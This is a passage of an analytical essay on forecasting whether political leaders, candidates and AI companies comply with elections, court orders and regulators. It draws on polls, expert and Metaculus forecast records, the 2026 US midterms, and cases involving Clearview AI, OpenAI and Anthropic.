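Most real disputes involve groups, such as parties, unions or army units, which might be more calculating than individuals. Cason and Mui (2015) tested this in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* by giving every role to a group. Leaders broke the rule and subordinates resisted at the same rates as when individuals played, and communication could again help to deter leaders. A forecaster therefore has reason to check whether a leader's opponents can talk to each other, for example whether the government can shut down the internet or has already broken up independent unions. Because the games involve small sums of money and no risk of arrest, their percentages should not go into a forecast.

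### What a hypothetical vote leaves out

The surveys could overestimate how many people would act. Voting against an imaginary candidate is private and risks nothing, whereas someone who joins a protest could lose her job or her life and has to guess whether others will come. The surveys could also underestimate the number, because a real refusal gets weeks of news coverage, while a respondent may read one line about a refusal among a dozen other facts.

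The surveys also sample the wrong people for many refusals. Trump and Bolsonaro needed help from officials and commanders who, unlike the voters surveyed, had legal duties and could lose their careers or go to prison. Maduro also depended on his security forces rather than on voters.

Most of these experiments measure a penalty at the next election. That penalty matters to a government deciding whether to obey a court, because the government still expects to face the voters. A president who has just lost an election and is thinking of staying in office has much less reason to worry about it, since she may not intend to let the voters choose again.

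### Whose opinion to watch

National polls may overstate the political risk of defiance for a president whose own party is more willing to accept it. In September 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) found that 84% of Americans thought a president must obey the Supreme Court and 16% thought he could ignore it. If Republicans made up 45% of the sample and everyone in that 16% was a Republican, 36% of Republicans would think he could ignore the court. A Republican president might care much more about that figure than about the national 84%.

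Statements about voting have the same problem. In Verasight's *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (2026), 55% of Americans said they were unlikely to vote for an official who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision. Many of them would never have voted for that official, and others might change their minds on learning that the official belonged to their party. Graham and Svolik's experiment, in which 13% of supporters deserted an undemocratic candidate from their own party, gives a better starting point for the United States.

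Opinion among a leader's own supporters should therefore usually predict compliance better than opinion overall, because those are the people whose support she can lose. This is an inference from the experiments, since nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of poll with what leaders then did. There are exceptions, because losing a few unaligned voters can decide a close contest, and the size of a protest depends heavily on how many opponents are willing to turn out.

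A poll would be most useful if it asked the leader's own voters about a specific ruling or election and mentioned the excuse she is likely to give. General questions about the rule of law are less informative. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, found that the effect of people's support for the rule of law on their acceptance of American court decisions depended on whether their own group or the other side benefited. In a poll reported in States United's *Americans Agree*, 23% of Republicans neither agreed nor disagreed that Trump should respect court rulings, and reminding respondents about checks and balances did not raise overall agreement. These undecided Republicans may wait to hear what their party's leaders say, so a forecaster should also find out whether any prominent member of the party has promised to oppose a refusal.

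## Forecasting records: how well refusals have been predicted

Nobody appears to have kept a long, scored record of forecasts about whether losers will comply. The closest substitutes are statistical models of coups and democratic decline, surveys of political scientists, and questions on forecasting websites. Most of these estimate the overall chance of an event, which combines the chance that an actor loses with the chance that it then refuses.

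### Statistical models of coups and democratic decline

CoupCast, a project started by the One Earth Future Foundation, estimated the chance of a coup attempt in each country every month. Its inputs included the leader's time in office, the type of government, earlier coups and how close the next election was.

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, built a model for V-Dem, a project that collects country experts' ratings of political institutions. V-Dem sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The model estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one category within two years. It averages the results of several statistical methods that use V-Dem's ratings and data on the economy and past conflict.

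A model with many inputs can fit the past very well by fitting coincidences in the data. To guard against this, researchers train it on the years up to, for example, 2010, have it forecast 2011 and 2012, then move the cutoff forward a year and repeat. This test can still overstate the accuracy of a model that relies on expert ratings, because an expert who rates or revises a past year may already know that democracy collapsed soon afterwards and may mark the earlier year down as a result.

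Goldstone and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, reported that their model forecast instability two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. It used only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination. The model covered civil wars as well as sudden losses of democracy.

A model with 80% accuracy still produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries will have a crisis, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the stable ones. It will flag two or three of the crisis countries and about 31 of the stable ones, so only about 7% of its alarms will be right. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crises. If the model flags only 1% of stable countries and 30% of crisis countries, more than a third of its alarms will be right, but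 it will miss 70% of crises.

This problem is worse for monthly coup forecasts. If there are four coup attempts a year among 200 countries, the average country's risk is about 0.17% a month. A country with ten times that risk will still have no attempt in about 98% of months. Someone who always forecasts "no coup" will be right more than 99% of the time, so researchers usually test whether a model assigns higher risk to the countries that had coups than to those that did not.

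These models predict events that are only loosely related to refusals. Most coups remove a sitting leader, whereas a refusal is an attempt to keep one in place. A failed refusal may not lower a country's V-Dem category, and a successful one may not either if the country was already an autocracy. A forecaster can reasonably use the models to judge how fragile a country is, but a high score does not mean its president is likely to resist after losing.

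### Political scientists' forecasts about the United States

Little and Bright Line Watch reviewed four earlier surveys in which political scientists estimated the chances of bad events for American democracy. They could determine the outcomes of 69 of these events, which averaged about 254 forecasts each. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them occurred.

The gap was largest in October 2024, when experts' forecasts averaged 44% and 11% of the events occurred. Part of that gap may have come from misjudging who would lose. Experts thought it very likely, for example, that Trump would attack the shift towards Democrats as postal votes were counted, and that he would encourage violence or intimidation during the voting or counting. He won, so he had much less reason to attack the shift than if he had been losing.

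Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, though they still overestimated by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than saying 50% every time. People who had completed ten or more Bright Line Watch surveys did better than those who had completed one or two. These differences help in deciding whose forecast to trust, but the groups overlap, so a forecaster should not apply a separate discount for each.

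The raw forecasts also scored poorly against a harder benchmark than a constant 50% forecast. Someone who knew the 22% rate in advance and applied it to every event would have had a mean squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts, unadjusted | 0.20 |
| Median expert, unadjusted | 0.17 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
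| Individual experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median expert, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

Taking the median helps because individual errors partly cancel out. It does not remove a bias that most experts share, so the second step is also needed.

For that step, Little fitted a smooth curve relating the median forecast to how often the events happened. The curve can bend freely but has to stay between 0% and 100%. To adjust a new forecast, you find the experts' median on the curve and read off the corresponding rate. Bright Line Watch has applied the correction to forecasts about Trump's second term:

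| Event | Experts' median | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alter or delay economic data | 80% | 65% |
| The United States imprisons a citizen abroad | 70% | 41% |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% |
| The government suspends habeas corpus | 50% | 14% |

The correction is largest in the middle of the scale because only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% occurred, the indictment of Joe Biden's son Hunter, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. There were 69 events in all. The experts therefore separated likely events from unlikely ones well, even though their percentages were too high.

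The range in between contains only 13 events, so there is much less evidence there. If 22% of the 69 means that 15 events occurred, only about one of those 13 did. The curve still turns a 70% forecast into 41%, because it has to climb smoothly towards the high rate above 75%. An adjusted forecast in this range is mostly interpolation, and the true rate could easily be much lower.

The score of 0.10 is probably also too good, because Little scored the adjusted forecasts on the same events he used to fit the curve. Many of the events involved Trump, and several depended on the same elections, so there are fewer than 69 independent tests. The correction may work less well for another country or leader.

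A fairer test is under way, using forecasts that experts made in September 2025 about events before 2027. The adjusted expert forecasts were 53% that the government would try to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship for later conduct, and 41% that senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue a critic or opponent of the president. Both events had happened by August 2026. Events that happen can be recorded at once, but most of those that do not happen cannot be confirmed until the end of 2026, so scoring the forecasts early makes pessimists look more accurate than they are. These two results alone therefore do not show that the adjustment went too far.

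### The US Democracy Threat Index

In September 2025 the experts answered questions written for the US Democracy Threat Index, which Bright Line Watch and the forecasting website Metaculus launched that December. Anyone can post a probability on Metaculus, and the site combines them, giving more weight to recent ones. The index has 39 questions about observable events, each asked separately for 2025–26 and 2027–28, and its value is the average of the Metaculus probabilities (Metaculus, 2025). Accurate forecasters share a $10,000 prize pool.

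By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still tracked for 2025–26 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). They included the five events that Metaculus forecasters had thought most likely, and two that the forecasters had given probabilities of 13% and 7%.

Critics have mostly objected to the choice of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* cites the questions about payments for government favours, which mention cryptocurrencies linked to the president. It describes this as a form of corruption that only Republicans have practised so far. Omitting it would have biased the index against Democrats, but including it raises the suspicion that the authors searched harder for Republican misconduct.

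A commenter on the announcement called Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics who had listed things they expected the Trump administration to do. The commenter also disputed the recorded answer on whether officials had bent procedures to protect the president's family during Joe Biden's presidency. Metaculus agreed to reconsider the label "nonpartisan", and replied that Bright Line Watch had strongly criticised the Biden administration and that the project would test its experts against actual outcomes.

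These objections are strongest against comparisons over time. Metaculus filled in answers for 2021–24 using questions written in 2025. Question writers looking for new threats tend to pick things that have not happened before, so the earlier years would look safer even if nothing had changed. A biased list of questions also affects the average, but it hardly affects whether a forecast about one clearly defined event was accurate. Individual questions are therefore more useful than the index for predicting compliance.

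### Experts, Metaculus and AI forecasters compared

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists for probabilities on six of the questions and compared their answers with forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems. The AI systems had each ranked highly in a separate Metaculus tournament open to people and AI. Mantic had come eighth out of more than 550 entrants, Preseen third out of more than 1,200, and FutureSearch was sixth out of more than 500 in a tournament that was still running.

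One question was whether two or more losing candidates for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede in competitive races in 2026. The adjusted expert forecast was 14%, compared with 17% from Metaculus, 26% from Preseen, 37% from FutureSearch and 42% from Mantic. Metaculus' answers for the two previous election cycles were both "No", according to the related questions listed in its *Will three or more competitive Senate or governor races hold no general election debates*. Two cycles are too few to establish a base rate, but they slightly favour the lower forecasts.

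The forecasters split differently on whether the president or another official would direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–28. Metaculus put the chance at 45%, while the adjusted experts and the AI systems all put it between 11% and 24%. The record since January 2025 favours the lower range, because officials have usually delayed or argued about an order's meaning rather than openly telling anyone to disregard it. But that could change quickly if the government lost patience with the courts, and nobody can score these forecasts fully until the end of 2028.

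Metaculus forecasters had already lowered their probability of the same event happening before 2027 from 63% in September 2025 to 19% the following August. The shorter time remaining can explain most of this fall, without any change of opinion about the government. If the risk is constant from month to month, a 63% chance over nearly 16 months becomes about 25% when fewer than five months remain and the event has not happened. A forecaster who sees a falling probability should therefore check how much of the fall is due to the passage of time.

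The AI systems disagreed partly because they used different base rates. For investigations of the president's opponents, for example, a forecaster could use either the decades since Watergate or only 2025 and 2026, depending on whether they thought the old restraints still applied. Mantic's explanations in 2025 relied heavily on historical frequencies, and it gave only an 18% chance to an attempt to revoke someone's citizenship, which later happened. Historical frequencies helped it elsewhere, though, since most of the events that alarm experts do not occur.

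### What happened after the 2026 midterms

A forecaster had some reason to expect refusals to accept the results of the 3 November 2026 vote. In July, only 25% of Republicans said American elections were free of pervasive fraud, down from 50% in February 2025, and Trump had kept claiming fraud was everywhere.

Democrats then won the Senate 56 seats to 44. The next morning, people who had claimed for months that the vote would be rigged "appear to be accepting crushing defeats", according to Wired (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses*, 2026). A week later, The New York Times suggested that failure to concede might be more frequent than ever (Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a candidate can fail to concede without contesting the result.

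Trump sent mixed signals about accepting the 2026 midterm results. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reported that election officials and researchers were watching whether he would lead his party towards claims of fraud or accept ordinary explanations for the defeat. His wavering may have given losing Republicans less direction than his flat rejection of defeat did in 2020, but the size of the midterm defeat would also have discouraged challenges.

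The Senate race in Alaska came closest to the kind of refusal in the Metaculus question. Dan Sullivan, the Republican incumbent, was losing to the Democrat Mary Peltola, and a retired teacher also called Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. The Justice Department went to court to stop Alaska from certifying the senator's defeat if he lost by fewer votes than the other Sullivan received, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 1 November.

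On 16 November Senator Dan Sullivan's campaign said it would wait until officials had counted and certified every legal vote. Rivas (2026), in *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won’t concede Alaska Senate race*, called this defiance and saw signs of a drawn-out fight. The article appeared in Democracy Docket, whose founder chairs the law firm representing the campaign of Sullivan's opponent, Peltola. Alaska certified the result on 23 November, with Peltola on 50.1% and Sullivan on 45.8%. Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, reported that Sullivan accepted the result the next day but said investigations into the race should continue.

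Sullivan had done what his campaign said he would do. A candidate who says he is waiting for a dated event, such as certification, is more likely to concede than one whose refusal is open-ended, because he loses his excuse for holding out once the date passes. Forecasters could have made a similar misreading in 2024. In mid-November, Eric Hovde of Wisconsin and Kari Lake of Arizona were both refusing to concede Senate races, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Two Republicans who lost their Senate races refuse to concede* (2024). Two refusals would have been enough for a "Yes", but Hovde conceded a few days later.

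Other holdouts in 2026 do not clearly count towards the question. Representative Lauren Boebert of Colorado would not concede after CNN projected her defeat (Henderson, 2026, *Lauren Boebert Refuses to Concede to Eileen Laubacher*), but hers was a House race. Doug Jones, the Democratic candidate for governor of Alabama, declined to concede on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*), but that was only a few hours after the polls closed, and the question covers only competitive races.

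In Colorado the refusals came from party representatives rather than losing candidates. Republican members of the canvass boards, which check the count, declined to sign the results in six counties. The member in Boulder County said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing but could not verify enough of the voting system. The results stood because state law requires only a majority of each board to sign, and the secretary of state certified the statewide result on 27 November (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Some board members had also refused in 2023 and 2024 (Hausmann, 2026, *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*).

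Someone forecasting from the Colorado headlines could have badly overestimated the danger of blocked certification. A member of a board that decides by majority can refuse to certify with almost no effort or consequences, so such refusals may become routine. Forecasters had treated blocked certification as a separate event from individual refusals, and the experts, Metaculus and the AI systems all gave it an extremely low probability.

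The question about candidates refusing to concede had no reported resolution by 5 December 2026. Metaculus cannot record a "No" before 31 December unless a "Yes" becomes impossible. After Sullivan's concession, a "Yes" would need two other losers in competitive races to have held out, so "No" looks much more likely. The squared errors would be:

| Forecaster | Probability of "Yes" | Squared error if "No" | Squared error if "Yes" |
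|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, adjusted | 14% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Metaculus | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Preseen | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| FutureSearch | 37% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Mantic | 42% | 0.18 | 0.34 |

A "No" would be only weak evidence that the experts are better than Mantic at this kind of question. The experts gave "No" an 86% chance and Mantic gave it 58%, so that outcome would favour the experts by about 1.5 to 1. The Democratic landslide may also have discouraged potential refusers unusually strongly. A closer election could have produced more refusals even if the candidates had the same attitudes.

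Metaculus forecasters have also erred towards optimism. Before the 2020 election, they gave a 63% chance that either Trump or Biden would concede by 17 November (Metaculus' *Will either Joe Biden or Donald Trump concede in the 2020 US presidential elections* (2020)). Neither did, giving a squared error of 0.40. The pessimism found among political scientists is therefore not general enough for forecasters to correct for it everywhere.

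### Disagreements about what has already happened

Forecasters can agree about a government's behaviour and still give very different probabilities if they read the question differently. In the July 2026 comparison, Preseen gave a 67% chance that officials would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order during 2025–26, while Mantic gave 8%, FutureSearch 14% and Metaculus 19%. Preseen had judged that something that had already happened probably met the criteria. It gave only 15% for 2027–28, a much longer period than what remained of 2026, because that period had not begun and no past event could count.

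The same thing happened across the index. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.30 for 2025–26 but 0.88 for 2027–28. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts rose and fell exactly together. Much of the apparent disagreement about American democracy in 2025–26 was therefore about the wording of questions and the evidence already available.

The AI systems sometimes correctly identified that an event had already happened. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. Metaculus then resolved the question as "Yes". In four other cases, Bright Line Watch thought the evidence that Preseen or FutureSearch relied on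 was too weak to recommend a "Yes".

These episodes complicate comparisons of accuracy. A system can get an excellent score without predicting anything if it finds an event that has already happened but was overlooked. It can also get a terrible score despite sound political analysis if it interprets the rules too loosely. To measure skill at predicting refusals, a scorer should separate questions about future conduct from questions about whether past conduct counts under the rules.

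The problem is worse when a question uses vague words such as "ignore" or "defy". Traders put the chance at 40% in Manifold's *Will a sitting US President refuse to follow or ignore a Supreme Court ruling*, a play-money market with a 2032 deadline. The market's creator stopped answering questions, so a moderator had to decide whether a president had already done this. She considered the order to "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's return, the delayed enforcement of a law banning TikTok, and Biden's boast that the Supreme Court "didn't stop" him from forgiving student loans.

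The moderator decided that none of these was enough. She required either extremely blatant conduct or a judge holding officials in contempt for ignoring a Supreme Court ruling. Traders who bet before she explained this might have been betting on a much broader event.

A narrower question can have a higher probability than a broader one. Forecasters put a 52% chance on a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt over a Supreme Court ruling before 20 January 2029, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Will a federal court rule that the Trump administration violated the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). Such a finding would probably be enough for a "Yes" on Manifold, which also allows three more years and counts other kinds of defiance. Manifold's probability should therefore be the higher of the two, but it is 40%. The forecasts come from different crowds and may date from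 different months, but the gap is still a good reason to read a market's rules before using its probability.

Concession is easier to define, but the exact terms and timing still affect the result. Good Judgment Open's *Will a major party's presidential campaign concede defeat in the 2024 election* (2024) counted an acknowledgement that the other candidate would be certified as the winner as a concession, and stayed open for 24 hours in case of a retraction. That would have been too short to catch Yahya Jammeh's retraction, which came after a week. Under a deadline of 17 November, like the one in the 2020 question, Sullivan would have counted as not conceding, although he accepted defeat a week later.

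### Forecasts that depend on a loss

There is very little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts of refusal are. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked experts to assume that a losing candidate for governor or the Senate had refused to concede. On average, they gave a 27% chance that either the loser or nobody would have been sworn in by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high, but it has no past forecasts of this type to use in correcting it.

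Multiplying that 27% by the adjusted 14% chance of refusals gives a little under 4% for a refusal that also keeps the winner out. This is a rough estimate because the 14% is for two or more refusals and the 27% is for the first case. It also concerns whether resistance succeeds, the fourth link in the chain. The corresponding estimate for court orders was higher: if officials directed law enforcement not to enforce an order in 2027–28, experts gave a 43% chance that nobody would have carried out the order before Inauguration Day in 2029.

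People and AI systems asked to assume that an event has happened can also fail to do so. Bright Line Watch suspects that some experts answered as if the event might not have happened, and FutureSearch made this error explicitly in one of its explanations. The error leads to too low a probability for anything that can happen only after the refusal. A simple check is to ask for three numbers (the chance of a loss, the chance of refusal given a loss, and the chance of both) and see whether the first two multiply to give the third.

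Some conditional forecasts can never be scored. Before the 2024 election, Metaculus asked whether any electors would vote against their pledged candidate, first assuming the election would be considered fraudulent and then assuming it would not. Sixteen forecasters put the chances at 51% and 45%. The election was not considered fraudulent, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and scored only the second. Most forecasts about what a president would do after losing will also be annulled if the president wins.

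Forecasts of whether leaders will refuse to accept a loss can be tested only on those who lose, so testing is slow. Suppose a forecaster studies 100 leaders, each with a 30% chance of losing, and gives each a 20% chance of refusing after a loss. About 30 will lose, and six should refuse. If the true chance of refusal were 10%, about three would refuse, and a difference of three could easily be luck. Even decades of elections in one country could be too few to show that bad conditional forecasts were wrong.

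Readers can sometimes work out a conditional forecast from an unconditional one. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the losing presidential candidate in 2028 would not concede at 40%. This forecast combines two possible losers. If each party has a 50% chance of losing and a defeated Democrat has a 10% chance of refusing to concede, a defeated Republican would need a 70% chance of refusing for the total to be 40%. If the Republican has a 60% chance of losing, the required chance of refusing falls to 60%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a moderate-looking forecast can imply a high chance that one party's candidate would refuse to concede after losing.

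If an incumbent who controls the election commission and most of the media officially loses, the opposition probably won by too much to hide. That makes refusal less likely to succeed, as it did for Orbán. A forecaster who pictures a narrow defeat may therefore overestimate the chance of refusal. It is better to estimate how likely a narrow defeat and a heavy one would each be if the leader loses, forecast the response to each, and weight the two forecasts by those probabilities.

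## Case reports: how AI developers have responded to oversight

Forecasters who want a base rate for AI developers have very few cases, and these differ in kind. One company left several regulators' fines unpaid. Another dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A third rewrote a self-imposed safety promise. Only the first case involved disobeying someone with the legal power to give orders.

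The record is more useful when sorted by how binding each outcome was. Orders from courts and regulators legally bind a company, and a board's decision binds the company's officers. A company's own rule lasts only until the company changes it, and a government's request binds no one. A developer that changes its own rule or declines a request has not defied an order, though either act may be evidence of how it would treat one.

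### Clearview AI and the European privacy fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces the ability to search them. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and ordered it to stop using data on their countries' residents. Its fines in Europe total nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

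In October 2022 the French regulator fined Clearview €20 million and gave it two months to comply and to prove that it had. Clearview sent no proof, so the regulator added €5.2 million in April 2023 (EDPB's official notice, *Facial recognition*). The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, along with four orders that carried further penalties. Clearview's chief legal officer replied that the company had no office or customers in the EU, and called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable" (Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*).

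Clearview did not appeal most of these decisions and has not paid the fines, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. An investigation by Solomon (2025) found that it had apparently not deleted Europeans' data either. Clearview may sincerely believe that EU law does not apply to it, but it could have appealed on that ground. Ignoring the decisions while calling them unenforceable is open defiance, much like China's response to the South China Sea award.

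The British case is different because Clearview appealed. The Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Leaving the fine unpaid while the courts decide is not evasion.

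Unpaid fines are generally a poor measure of defiance. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in privacy fines but collected barely €20 million, mainly because courts must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. Counting every unpaid fine as a refusal would make Google and Meta seem about as defiant as Clearview.

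Clearview's incentives explain its conduct well. It has almost nothing in the EU for a regulator to seize, and it has argued in the British case that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It may also be unable to pay. In an American class action, it offered the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company because it did not have the cash.

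Clearview AI behaved differently in the United States, where it has customers and courts can enforce rulings against it. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, it agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to sell nothing to the state's police for five years, according to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) in the litigation database DAIL. The privacy group noyb is now trying to make refusal riskier for the company in Europe. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives could face prison.

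### Orders that developers obeyed while objecting

OpenAI also had no office in the EU when Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. It immediately withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI deferred to the Italian government, though "we think we are following all privacy laws". Four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI had many European users and wanted more, so the regulator could put pressure on it by restricting its access to the market.

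The same regulator issued a similar order in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. States can sometimes act without the developer's help. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards.

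American copyright cases have produced many smaller orders. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI told the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, since they might contain evidence. OpenAI publicly attacked the order as a threat to its users' privacy and appealed to a more senior judge, who ruled against it in June. It still complied throughout, keeping the conversations in a separate, restricted store. Its duty to keep new conversations ended in September.

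Copyright cases with larger potential damages tend not to reach a judgment. In 2025 Anthropic faced a trial over roughly 480,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Companies have good reason to settle cases they could not afford to lose, so there is little evidence of whether a developer would pay a ruinous judgment.

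Anthropic received the hardest order so far on 12 June 2026, three days after it publicly launched its model Claude Fable 5. The US Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models that evening for all customers, including Americans. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

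Anthropic went further than the order required and shut down access for all users, presumably because it could not quickly tell which ones were foreign. This was the safest way to comply, but it meant that American customers also lost access, and they might complain to their government. The company then negotiated. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

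Two features of this case limit what a forecaster can learn from it. Breaking export controls can lead to prison, so most executives would obey such an order whatever they thought of it. The government also never published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of what it required.

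Anthropic also sued the government after the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026 (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026)). The department applied the label after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal was a position in a contract negotiation, and the label mostly restricts what the department and its contractors may buy, so Anthropic had little to obey or disobey.

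| Binding order | What it demanded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators to Clearview, 2022–24 | Fines, and an end to using residents' data | Unpaid, data apparently kept |
| Italy to OpenAI, 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data | Withdrew ChatGPT for four weeks |
| Italy to DeepSeek, 2025 | Stop processing Italians' data | Had denied that the law applied |
| New York court to OpenAI, 2025 | Keep conversations due for deletion | Kept them while appealing |
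| US Commerce Department to Anthropic, 2026 | Cut off foreign users of two models | Cut off all users the same day |

The three orders to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence of how leading American developers respond to orders, and the companies obeyed all three. But if such companies refused 40% of orders, they would still obey three in a row about a fifth of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). The orders were also undemanding or short-lived, and the longest interruption to a product lasted four weeks. No publicly known order has required a leading developer to abandon a training run, destroy its best model or permanently give up a lead over its rivals.

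### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

The best-known contest over an AI developer took place inside OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The nonprofit's board had a duty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, but no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The company's announcement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Altman left, and Brockman resigned the same day.

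Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back, but it appointed a new interim chief executive. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

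| What OpenAI needed | Who controlled it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful chief executive | Four of six directors | Dismissed Altman |
| Staff | The employees themselves | Over 90% threatened to leave |
| Money | Microsoft and other investors | Pressed for Altman's return |
| Computing power | Microsoft | Offered it to Altman's new group |

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving, and each signature made the next one safer. Early refusals by American officials in 2020 probably made later ones easier in the same way.

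None of this was strictly defiance. Altman never claimed to be chief executive after his dismissal, employees may lawfully resign, and the board agreed to reinstate him. A question about whether he would comply with the dismissal could have resolved as "yes" on Friday, though he was back in the job within a week. Forecasters would have done better to ask who would be running the company a month later.

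Some people conclude that no board can control a developer whose staff and suppliers side with the chief executive, while others think this board failed because it handled the dismissal badly. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and never showed the staff its evidence, so employees had no reason to think that Altman had done something serious. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in May 2024 that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. Fewer employees might have signed the letter if they had heard that on the first day.

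OpenAI's own account of Altman's dismissal came from a law firm's review, which it summarised in March 2024. The review found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports its findings.

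State officials later had more success than the directors. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have sued to stop this. After discussions with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October it agreed to terms that keep the nonprofit in control and let a safety committee halt the release of a model. The attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers to enforce their decision. However, the agreement was a bargain and only partly a defeat for OpenAI, because it also let OpenAI convert its business into a more conventional company, which it badly wanted to do.

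### Voluntary commitments

Most rules for AI developers began as voluntary commitments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made commitments to the White House on testing, security, labelling AI-generated content and other matters. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what each had made public. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. For protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

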